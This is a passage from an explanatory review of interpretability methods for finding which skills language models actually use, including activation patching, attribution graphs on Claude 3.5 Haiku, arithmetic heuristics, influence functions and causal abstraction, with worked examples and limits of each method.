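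The researchers have to swap the right activations, though. The last layers of the Oakland run already represent the answer "Sacramento", so copying their activations would produce that answer even in a model that never represents the state. To guard against this, the researchers could put the same California activations into a sentence about the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If the activations represent California, the model should say "Los Angeles".

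Pan and colleagues' survey of multi-step reasoning describes experiments of this kind in which early layers identified the intermediate answer and later layers used it. Many failures occurred because the model identified the intermediate answer too late. Copying activations from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected some of these failures by leaving the model enough layers for the second step. Another group found no internal representation of the intermediate answer on questions that models tended to answer by a shortcut.

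### How researchers build an attribution graph

Patching tests a step that the researchers already suspect. An attribution graph can also reveal steps they hadn't thought of. It maps which internal features influenced which others, and the output, when the model produced one token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how they build one:

1. **Replace the neurons.** Since single neurons rarely stand for one concept, they train a set of features to imitate the MLP layers, with few features active at a time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, they trained 30 million features. About 235 of them are active on an average token.
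2. **Fit the replacement to one prompt.** They keep the attention patterns of the original run and add error terms for whatever the features get wrong. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the model on this prompt.
3. **Calculate the links.** The strength of a link is the activation of the first feature times the weight between the two. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, the link contributes 2. A feature's total input is the sum of the links that lead to it.
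4. **Prune the graph.** They keep the features and links with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the features and lowers the amount of behaviour explained by only 20%.
5. **Label the features.** They look at texts on which each feature is active, give it a name, and group features with similar roles by hand.
6. **Test the graph.** They suppress or swap groups of features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

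*Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library for finding such graphs. Anthropic released the library publicly, along with some graphs it hadn't yet analysed.

### How much of the computation a graph covers

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They found that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they describe come from that quarter. They say that even in these cases they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

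The features only approximate the model. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement for a small 18-layer model without any error terms, it predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. They excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the figure would be higher on ordinary text. For Haiku, they report only the features' error in reproducing the MLP outputs, which was 21.7%.

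When researchers add the error terms back, the output matches the original model's exactly, but nobody knows what the error terms stand for. In one example graph from the small model, 61% of the influence that reached the output had passed only through features. Pruning a graph leaves out more of the explanation. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that features accounted for all the important inputs. A more readable graph with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

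The graphs also don't show why an attention head attends to a particular position, only which information it moves from one position to another. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku names the opposite of "small", one crucial step seemed to work by redirecting attention, and the graph couldn't show it.

Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect on the second when they suppressed the first in the real model, and found a correlation of 0.72. Some checks of this kind can't fail, because the researchers hold activations fixed up to a certain layer, which guarantees that effects in those layers agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer.

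So a skill that appears in a graph and passes such a test was probably part of the computation, but the model may also have used skills that don't appear, since these could be in the error terms, the attention patterns or the pruned features.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In Haiku's graph for the Dallas sentence, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features and the features for "capital" then promote the answer "Austin". The graph also links Dallas directly to Austin.

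Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in turn. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. They also swapped Texas for California by suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". For places other than US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly for the swap to work.

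Someone labelling this question would probably write "two-step factual reasoning", and Haiku did use that skill on this prompt. But the question doesn't require it, because many texts mention Dallas and Austin together and a solver could answer from that association. A tester who wanted to measure two-step reasoning would filter out such questions. The trace shows that a model can take both steps even when a shortcut is available.

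It is harder to say how much each route contributed. After the swap, the direct links from Dallas still favoured Austin, but the model answered "Sacramento", so those links couldn't outweigh a strongly activated California. They might still have been enough to produce "Austin" without competition. Testing the direct route alone would require suppressing Texas without substituting another state, then checking whether the model still answers "Austin". Labelling the strategy as just "reasoning" or just "recall" would be wrong here, since both routes were active and supported the same answer.

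### 36 + 59

Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two groups of features. One group estimates the size of the answer, going from "something near 36 plus something near 60" to "the sum is near 92". The other deals only with the last digits. A feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two results give 95.

This works because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. If the estimate is 92, the candidates are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. Any estimate from 91 to 99 would also give 95. The model therefore needs only a rough estimate, as long as it gets the last digit right.

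When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit route failed but the estimate stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. These results are good evidence that the two routes are separate, but the account doesn't predict every answer.

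Lindsey and colleagues also prompted Haiku to explain how it had got 95. Its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. They computed a graph for the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the model hadn't switched to the school method. The explanation was partly right, because the model had combined the 6 and the 9 to get a final 5, but the graph contains no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in their training text, and learn to do arithmetic separately.

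A teacher might label this problem "addition with carrying". A solver like Haiku evidently doesn't need to carry to add two-digit numbers, because it has another method that works. A rough estimate wouldn't be enough for ten-digit numbers, because it would have to be within 5 of a total in the billions. The solver would need some way of handling the digits in between. Whether addition requires carrying therefore depends on both the solver and the length of the numbers.

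Wrong answers wouldn't easily reveal Haiku's method. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85. A solver that uses Haiku's method but estimates the sum at 89 would also get 85, since 85 is closer to 89 than 95 is. A tester would need many errors to tell the two apart. Forgetting to carry always makes the answer ten too low and happens only on sums with a carry, whereas a poor estimate can also make the answer ten too high.

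The last-digit feature was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one, the model had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year is 1995, which is 36 added to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. The feature was active because these two numbers end in 6 and 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with a feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A person labelling the skills needed to complete a citation would probably write "bibliographic knowledge" and not think of addition.

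### A bag of heuristics

An earlier study had found something similar in open models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (October 2024) concluded that models do arithmetic neither with a general algorithm nor from memory. They tested four models with about 6 to 70 billion parameters, mainly Llama 3 8B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =". The models had to answer without writing any steps.

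They first used activation patching to find the parts that matter. For each problem, they picked another one at random, such as "21 + 17 =", and copied the activations of one part of the model from the second problem into the first. They measured the effect with

E = ½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

Here r is the right answer to the first problem, 158, and r′ is the right answer to the second, 38. P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the swap. If the swap raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05 and lowers that of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4, then E = ½ (4 + 1) = 2.5. Parts with a high average E are important for arithmetic.

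A few attention heads mattered, mostly for copying the numbers and the operator to the last position. MLP layers in the second half of the model then built up the answer. When Nikankin and colleagues kept only the important parts and set everything else to its average activation, the right answer kept 96% of its score. In each of the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, were enough.

Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when both numbers fell within certain limits. Nikankin and colleagues wrote down several types of rule and counted a neuron as following one if the problems that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the rule covers. By this standard, 91% of the top 3,200 neurons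 for each operation followed at least one rule. No single rule gives the answer 158, but many of them raise its score slightly, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this set of rules a "bag of heuristics".

Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. In a test closer to tracing a single instance, the disabled neurons were chosen from those for the rules that applied to one problem. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. Disabling the same number of random neurons from the same set lowered accuracy much less.

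They also looked at why the model gets some problems wrong, expecting to find too few rules for them. On average, slightly more neurons applied to these problems than to the ones it got right, but the neurons gave less total support to the right answer. A model can therefore use the same skills on a problem it solves and on one it fails.

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge two limits to their analysis. People defined the types of rule, so the model may divide up the work differently. The models also process a number like 226 as a single token, so they couldn't easily have used the school method, which works digit by digit. Models that process digits separately might behave differently.

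### Heuristics or an algorithm?

Other researchers have described the same ability as an algorithm. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) contrasts the bag of heuristics with findings of attention heads that pass carries along, layers that first add columns and then deal with the carries, and a method called the "Clock".

The Clock adds numbers by turning each one into an angle on a circle and adding the angles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains it for a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours. On a circle with ten positions, each step is 36 degrees. In our sum, 36 + 59, the last digits are 6 and 9, which sit at 216 and 324 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, and 180 degrees is the position for 5.

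This circle gives the last digit but doesn't distinguish 85 from 95. On a circle with a hundred positions, 85 and 95 are 36 degrees apart, but 94 and 95 are only 3.6 degrees apart and easy to confuse. The network uses several circles at once, so numbers that are hard to distinguish on one can be distinguished on another. *Close enough?*, a later paper on multiplication errors, reports that Kantamneni and Tegmark found numbers arranged on a helix in larger language models, and that the helix plays a causal role in addition. The helix combines circles like these with a measure of overall size.

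The Clock has much in common with Haiku's method for 36 + 59. Ameisen and colleagues say that their features are essentially precise and imprecise versions of the Clock, and that their results also broadly agree with the bag of heuristics. Part of the disagreement therefore seems to be about terminology. "The sum ends in 5" and "the sum is near 92" are both narrow rules, but together they form a procedure that gives the exact answer to any two-digit sum if the estimate is good enough. The next section takes up a further problem, whether several accounts can fit the same network equally well.

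Later studies also suggest that the procedure is more general than the word "heuristics" implies. According to *Close enough?* (2026), Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. Another group found that errors on ten-digit sums tend to be off by one, and attributed them to noise in an internal carry signal. So models may do something like carrying when they add long numbers, even if Haiku doesn't when it adds 36 and 59.

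*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same addition mechanism for hours, days and months. For example, to find the month four months after November, it would add 11 and 4 to get 15, then convert 15 to 3, which is March. Just 28 neurons carry much of the mechanism's number information. The result covers only one model and three kinds of question, but it is good evidence of a reusable skill that falls under both "arithmetic" and "calendar knowledge".

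### Why a successful transplant may not explain the original answer

A successful swap has the same weakness as successful steering, because the model may have taken a different path before the intervention. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) gives an example.

The study taught small open models simple operations on strings of digits. Each skill was a block of 20 learned input vectors placed in front of the digits. One skill shifts the digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring pairs, turning 66473782 into 66747328. Nearly all the skills worked well alone. When a model had to apply two of them in one run, average accuracy was at most 7.6%. When the researchers ran the model twice, passing the first result to the second run, average accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%.

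To find out what went wrong, the researchers took internal states from runs in which a skill had worked and transplanted them into runs in which the combination of skills had failed. Accuracy rose by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cases. In 18 of those, the transplant also did better than one from a run with the wrong skill. The researchers therefore seemed to have found the step that failed.

They decline to do so, writing that restoring the right answer shows the effect of an intervention, "not that the natural failure follows that pathway". Their other tests support this caution. They had chosen the transplant location separately for each case. When they used one fixed location per model and a measure based on the first digit, only 7 of 39 cases beat every control. When they set the selected activations to average values, the result didn't change in any of 32 cases, so the model didn't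 seem to need those activations.

A pupil who can't do a two-step problem may succeed once the teacher writes down the result of the first step. The teacher still doesn't know why the pupil failed before, because the written result helps whether the pupil couldn't do the first step, did it but forgot the result, or misread the question.

The evidence for the Dallas route is stronger than in the study of combined skills, where only the transplant worked. The Texas features were active before anyone changed anything, suppressing features along the route changed the answer in sensible ways, and the swap produced the matching capital. The swap alone would have been just as weak as evidence for the Dallas route, because it shows only that Haiku has the skill of getting from California to Sacramento.

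The same study also found that skills with the same label aren't always interchangeable. The researchers trained some skills next to particular partners, then replaced each partner with another block that performed the same operation and scored at least 90% alone. On the smallest model, median accuracy on the combinations fell from 98.0% to 12.7%. Two blocks that any test would label "shift left" worked too differently inside the model for one to replace the other. These were artificial skills on models with at most 7 billion parameters, so the skills a model learns in ordinary training may combine better.

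### Long written solutions

An attribution graph explains one token. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person usually understands a graph within one or two hours, when the method works at all. At that rate, studying every token of a 15,000-token solution would take years, though most of the tokens may not be worth studying. For long solutions, researchers have instead followed a few representations through the text.

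Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, did this with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They gave it block-stacking puzzles that kept the same rules but replaced the names of the actions with misleading words, so that "pick up" became "attack". QwQ solved 96% of the puzzles with the ordinary names and 35% with the first set of misleading names. Its successful solutions with that set were typically 15,000 to 20,000 tokens long.

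Every 200 tokens, they recorded how the model represented each action, under 15 sets of names. At first, "attack" and the other words for picking up a block had quite different representations. These became more alike as the solutions went on, until the similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. The model seems to have learned what each word meant in the puzzle.

To test whether this helped, Kharlapenko and colleagues took representations from the late stages of successful solutions and added them to the early stages of other attempts. Accuracy rose by up to 10 points for some sets of names, but by less on average. Random changes to the early layers also helped, perhaps because they weakened the misleading meanings. From layer 20 onwards, the late representations helped more than random changes, and late representations averaged over all the sets of names helped most.

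This is fair evidence that the refined representations are useful, but the solutions don't depend on them very heavily. The model still did reasonably well when the researchers replaced its representations of all the actions with the same vector for a stretch of the text. It had thousands of tokens left in which to reread the rules and recover. So in a long solution, a model can repair damage through the text it writes as well as in later layers.

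The changes aren't specific to reasoning models either. QwQ's base model showed similar changes when it read QwQ's solutions, but it solved none of the renamed puzzles in its own attempts. The puzzles must therefore require some skill besides refining the meaning of the words.

When the names were random strings of letters, QwQ recognised the puzzle as a well-known one called Blocksworld and translated the strings back into the usual actions. Its solutions were then only about 2,000 tokens long. The two versions of the puzzle were logically identical, so a list of required skills would be the same for both, but changing the names shifted the model's strategy from working out their meanings to remembering a puzzle from its training. This difference was easier to see in the written reasoning than in the activations.

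### Tracing an answer to training documents

Researchers can also trace an answer back to the training documents that made the model more likely to give it. Barez and colleagues treat this as a separate family of methods from circuit tracing. If a model has memorised that 25 × 16 is 400, those documents should contain that product. If it calculates the answer instead, they should show how to multiply, and the same documents should also influence its answer to 47 × 36.

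Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared factual and mathematical questions in this way. The direct method would be to remove a document, train the model again and see how the answer's probability changes. That is far too expensive, so they estimated the effect with

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L

L is the model's error on the document, and f is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the answer. ∇L and ∇f measure how quickly L and f change with each weight, and H measures how quickly the slope of the training error changes. In a model with a single weight, if ∇f is 3, ∇L is −2 and H is 4, the influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. This is positive, so the document makes the answer more likely.

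They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or a simple equation. The models wrote out their steps. For each question, Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million training documents by influence and searched the top 500 for the answer:

| Questions | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
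|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

A document's influence on one slope question also predicted its influence on other slope questions, while factual questions usually showed no such relation. For the larger model, the top 100 documents by influence for every slope question included some that showed how to calculate a slope, as a formula or in code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models used a general procedure on the mathematical questions rather than retrieving the answers.

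The correlations are the best evidence for this. They mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, so shared wording can't explain them all, though some of the correlation seemed to come from how the steps were formatted. The table is weaker evidence because complete answers to the mathematical questions may be rare in the 5 million documents. When Ruis and colleagues searched part of the collection, they found some of the steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions but a full answer for only one. They found just three steps for the slope questions and equations together.

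The documents were also a small sample of the training text. Ruis and colleagues admit that the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample, but think this unlikely for such simple sums. Their analysis left out the later stage of training in which the models learned to follow instructions.

Even a perfect ranking would be better evidence of where a skill came from than of how the model answered one prompt. A pupil may have learned long multiplication from a textbook but still have answered 25 × 16 from memory. Influence scores come somewhat closer to showing how the model produced an answer, because they concern that particular answer. But a document can raise the probability of a worked solution by teaching the formula or by teaching how people usually lay out the steps, and the score is the same in both cases.

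## How can a measurement of employed skills be checked?

There is usually no record of the skills an ordinary language model used. If a method indicates that a model solved 25 × 16 by regrouping, researchers usually have nothing to check that result against, so a plausible method can still be wrong. They can first test the method on systems whose strategy they already know, because the system writes it out, because they trained the system to use it, or because they built the system from a program. But even a perfect score on these tests may not show that the method is correct, since two different strategies can both fit everything that happens inside a network.

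### Strategies that show in the text

In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) built a benchmark from six kinds of problem: adding lists, sorting, finding paths on a grid, solving linear equations, converting numbers to another base, and adding three-digit numbers. Each kind has three strategies that lead to the same answer through different written steps. To add 3, 7, 2 and 8, a solution can go from left to right (3 + 7 = 10, 10 + 2 = 12, 12 + 8 = 20) or in pairs (3 + 7 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10, 10 + 10 = 20). A program checks each solution and identifies its strategy.

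They trained two small Qwen models on a random mixture of these solutions, then tried to recover the strategies without using the labels. One part of their system chooses a code, which is a list of 64 numbers, and another part writes the solution given the problem and the code. Training rewards the system for using the code to predict tokens that the original model found hard to predict. In the list problem, the token after "3 + 7 = 10" is hard to predict because it is 10 if the solution adds from left to right and 2 if it adds in pairs. If the original model gives each a probability of ½, the token's "surprisal" is −log ½, or 0.69. A token with a probability of 0.99 has a surprisal of only 0.01, so it counts for much less.

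The labels come in only when Altabaa and Lafferty score the result. They choose a code for one problem, let the model solve it, and reuse the code on another problem of the same kind:

alignment = P(both solutions follow the same strategy)

The second problem matters because a code could mean "left to right" for one list and "in pairs" for the next. It would then distinguish the strategies on each list without consistently identifying any of them.

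With the standard training objective for such systems, the model still wrote valid solutions, but the codes didn't track the strategies. With the new objective, a code usually led to the same strategy on the second problem. As a control, Altabaa and Lafferty reversed the weighting so that training emphasised the most predictable tokens, and alignment between codes and strategies fell.

A system that ignored the code could still get a perfect score, though. If it chose among three strategies at random, it would score ⅓, but if it always added from left to right, it would score 1. Its solutions would also all be valid, so it would pass the study's other main test. The original model probably didn't do this, because the codes inferred from its solutions formed separate clusters for different strategies. But the score would be easier to interpret alongside the agreement expected by chance, given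 how often the system uses each strategy.

The benchmark also covers only strategies visible in the text, so a method that passes may still miss skills used in the underlying computation.

### Networks that learn to skip a step

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied whether a network uses the step it writes. They trained small three-layer transformers, the type of network behind language models, on arithmetic that wraps around at 97, as hours do at 12. Each example has a problem, one written step and an answer:

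a × b − c → d − c → answer

In the example 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96 (modulo 97), the written step is 18 − 19. With error-free data, a network could get the answer from the written step or directly from the problem. To make the two routes differ in accuracy, Wang and colleagues put random numbers into some of the problems and written steps but left the answers correct. One experiment did this to 1% of the problems and 10% of the steps. A network that follows the written step can then be right about 90% of the time, and one that works from the problem about 99%.

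Their main measure, the "interventional non-flip rate", is how often the network's preferred answer stays the same when they replace d with a random number. A rate near 0 means the answer depends on the written step, and a rate near 1 means it doesn't.

In this experiment, the networks first learned to follow the written step and later learned to skip it. In between, they seemed to compare the answers from the two methods, and they spread their guesses almost evenly over all the numbers when those answers differed. When errors in the steps were rare enough, the networks kept following the steps. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simple rules, since following the step takes one operation and solving the problem directly takes two.

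The same training setup didn't always produce the same strategy. When Wang and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, the changes came at different times, and some networks ended up in different phases. Researchers who want a network with a known strategy therefore have to confirm that the network uses it.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the networks problems of the form (a − b) × c or (a + b) × c, with arithmetic that wrapped around at 38. They treated c = 0, 2 or 19 as a shortcut, because the answer is then often 0 whatever a and b are. They conclude that the networks skipped the written step more often on these problems. In one sentence they report a lower non-flip rate on these problems, but their conclusion requires a higher rate, and their other measures also suggest it was higher.

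The non-flip rate would be higher on the shortcut problems even if the networks never skipped the step. When c is 0, the answer is 0 for every d. When c is 19, the answer depends only on whether d is even or odd, so a random replacement for d leaves the answer unchanged half the time, and when c is 2, it does so about 5% of the time. A network that always follows the written step would have a non-flip rate of about 52% on the shortcut problems, compared with 8% on all problems. Counting right answers after wrong written steps has the same flaw, since a wrong d times 0 is still 0. The shortcut experiment is therefore weak evidence of skipping unless the rates clearly exceed this baseline. The first experiment avoids the problem because any change to d changes the value of d − c.

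Moving the shortcut to a wrong answer gives a clearer result. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) tested models that reason partly in internal vectors instead of words. Some had trained on questions with a cue that marked the right answer. Their accuracy was close to 100% when the cue marked the right answer, 13% without the cue, and almost 0% when it marked a wrong answer. Models that had trained without cues stayed slightly above 60% wherever the cue was. The cue therefore misled only the models that had learned to follow it. A method for detecting shortcuts should tell these two groups apart.

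Labels for single solutions are harder to get. Zhang and colleagues used early confidence to detect shortcuts, and they got their labels by comparing answers with and without a hint. These labels leave out cases where the model used the hint on a problem it could also have solved without it.

### Networks built from a program

Researchers can also build a strategy into a network. The Tracr compiler turns short programs into transformers in which each part has a known job. InterpBench, a benchmark based on Tracr, contains networks that keep a program's structure but have weights and activations closer to those of ordinary trained networks.

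*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) turns these networks into a test for AI agents. The test has 84 circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task, with 163 labelled components in total. The agent is told where the circuit is and must work out what each component does. The original program supplies the right answer. Because the tasks vary, the agent is also less likely to recall the answer from a published paper about a famous circuit.

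Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used InterpBench to test the score by which researchers choose between circuits. To calculate it, researchers keep the signals inside the circuit, replace those outside it, and compare the output with that of the full network:

F = −average of D(full network ‖ circuit)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The best possible score is therefore 0.

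Geng and colleagues used ten InterpBench networks and four tasks for which other researchers had published circuits in ordinary language models. They made rival circuits of equal size by swapping some components for others. They then tested which circuit matched the full network's answers more often on new prompts, and counted how often the worse circuit had received the better score. The known InterpBench circuits agreed with their networks at least 97% of the time.

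The results depended heavily on what replaced the outside signals. In comparisons between one network's known circuit and altered versions, the worse circuit scored higher 1.1% of the time when the replacements came from other prompts, and never when they were averages. When the replacements were zeros, the worse circuit scored higher 71.7% of the time, and in those cases it agreed with the full network 61 percentage points less often than the better circuit did. A circuit can apparently score well because its components still work when inputs are missing, even if it reproduces the network's normal behaviour badly.

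Geng and colleagues also compared circuits that four automatic search methods found in the ordinary language models. The score ranked the worse of two circuits higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, even with replacements from other prompts. A better search wouldn't correct this, because the score could still rank the better circuit lower.

Some of these mistakes matter little. When the replacements come from other prompts, mistakes in comparisons with a known or published circuit lower agreement by less than 1.5 points on average for every task. Like the score, the test of which circuit is better replaces outside signals, so it may have some of the same bias. The test also compares circuits only by their answers, so two circuits that reach the same answers by different methods count as equally good.

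### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a stricter test, which also compares intermediate steps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain it with a small network that receives four numbers, each 0 or 1. The proposed algorithm checks whether the first two are equal, checks whether the last two are equal, and then reports whether the two checks gave the same result. The test has three steps:

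1. **Map the network to the algorithm.** Two units in the network compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 if the first two inputs are equal, and otherwise one of them is 1. Together, these units represent the first check.
2. **Swap a state.** Run the network on 0, 0, 1, 1, but give these two units the values they have on 0, 1, 1, 1.
3. **Compare the outputs.** In the algorithm, the first check now says "unequal" and the second still says "equal", so the checks disagree. The network should report a disagreement too.

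Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the model's output matches the algorithm's. Swapping Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly tested one intermediate result. A full test covers every variable in the algorithm and many pairs of inputs.

The result depends on how researchers divide the network into variables. A second system could compute the final answer from all four inputs in one step and also record whether the first two are equal, but never use the record. Comparing the first two inputs would then not be an employed skill, because the answer doesn't depend on it. Yet Geiger and colleagues show that a reversible translation turns this system into the original algorithm. The unused record becomes the first check, and whether the record matches the final answer becomes the second. Under this new description, the answer does depend on comparing the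 first two inputs, so the comparison counts as an employed skill.

### Several explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations pass such tests. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for this is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could try every possible circuit.

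A search of the network found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had an average of about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be implemented. It found 159 mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

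Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. A language model is far larger than these networks but also performs far more tasks, so it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

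These counts overstate the problem for someone who wants to know which skill a network used. Méloux and colleagues count one algorithm in two places as two explanations, although the skill would be the same. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, which leaves few ways to tell algorithms apart. But both candidate algorithms passed every swap, so a perfect score doesn't establish which strategy a network uses.

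*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can fit any network that solves it, under a few conditions. The main ones are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and can lead to any output. Roughly, the mapping can recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and produce new activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer.

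They also trained such mappings on language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks one. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm fitted models with random weights perfectly, although those models can't do the task. With a linear mapping, which only rotates or reflects the activations, the fit to the largest model came close to perfect only after full training.

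### Which explanations to accept

One reply is to restrict the mapping. If each variable must have its own units, the system with the unused record no longer matches the original algorithm, because the second check would have to use the units for the first. This rule may be too strict for language models, which spread a concept over many neurons. Linear mappings allow for that, but they miss information that a network stores in a nonlinear form. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be. A network with random weights can serve as a control, as random labels did for Hewitt and Liang's probes. If a mapping finds regrouping equally well in a trained network and an untrained one, its success is not evidence of what the trained network does.

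Another reply is to require the mapping to succeed on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues argue that debates about mappings are most productive when tied to generalisation and prediction. Sutter and colleagues accept that the mapping in their proof is extremely overfitted and might not be learnable from limited data. For one algorithm in another of their tasks, even flexible mappings did no better than guessing, though they think a larger mapping would have worked. But the perfect scores on random networks came from test sentences that the mapping hadn't trained on, so success on new examples of the same kind is not enough. A mapping that finds regrouping in two-digit problems should also predict the effect of swaps in problems with longer numbers or a different format.

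Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting several explanations, as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. They point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different entities but make identical predictions. Accepting several explanations is reasonable for skills if the surviving explanations agree about the skill, or if no problem or intervention could tell them apart. It doesn't help choose between recall and regrouping, because those strategies lead to different predictions about problems such as 25 × 28.

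Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always help either. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuits still left several candidates in their experiments. They suggest that an explanation should also account for the parts it leaves out and pass several kinds of test.

### Testing a method that detects regrouping

Suppose researchers have a method meant to tell whether a network solves 25 × 16 by regrouping. They should first name the alternatives, such as long multiplication and recall, and write down what each predicts, because the method's answer can't be tested against an alternative that nobody has specified. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for claims about models' internals to be falsifiable.

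The researchers then need networks whose strategy they know. They could train some networks to regroup and others to use long multiplication, and teach all of them that 25 × 4 is 110. A network that regroups should then answer 440 to 25 × 16, while one that multiplies 25 by 6 and by 10 should answer 400. This confirms the strategy without using the method under test. Training can turn out differently each time, so they should check every network this way and train several for each strategy.

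As controls, the researchers should apply the method to networks with random weights and calculate the result it would give for a network that never regroups. Wang and colleagues' shortcut problems show why the second control matters. The researchers should also settle the method's details using one set of networks and problems, then test it on others, including problems with longer numbers.

A method that passes a test on networks with known strategies may do much worse on an ordinary model. Suppose it detects 90% of shortcuts and wrongly flags 10% of other solutions. If half the solutions in the test are shortcuts, 90% of its flags are right. But if a model takes a shortcut on only 50 of 1,000 problems, the method flags 45 of those and 95 of the others, so only 32% of its flags are right. The error rates could also change, because the test networks are much smaller than leading language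 models and do far fewer things. A method that fails on the test networks is unlikely to be reliable on a larger model, but one that succeeds still needs testing on the larger model, for example by planting a shortcut in that model and checking whether the method finds it.
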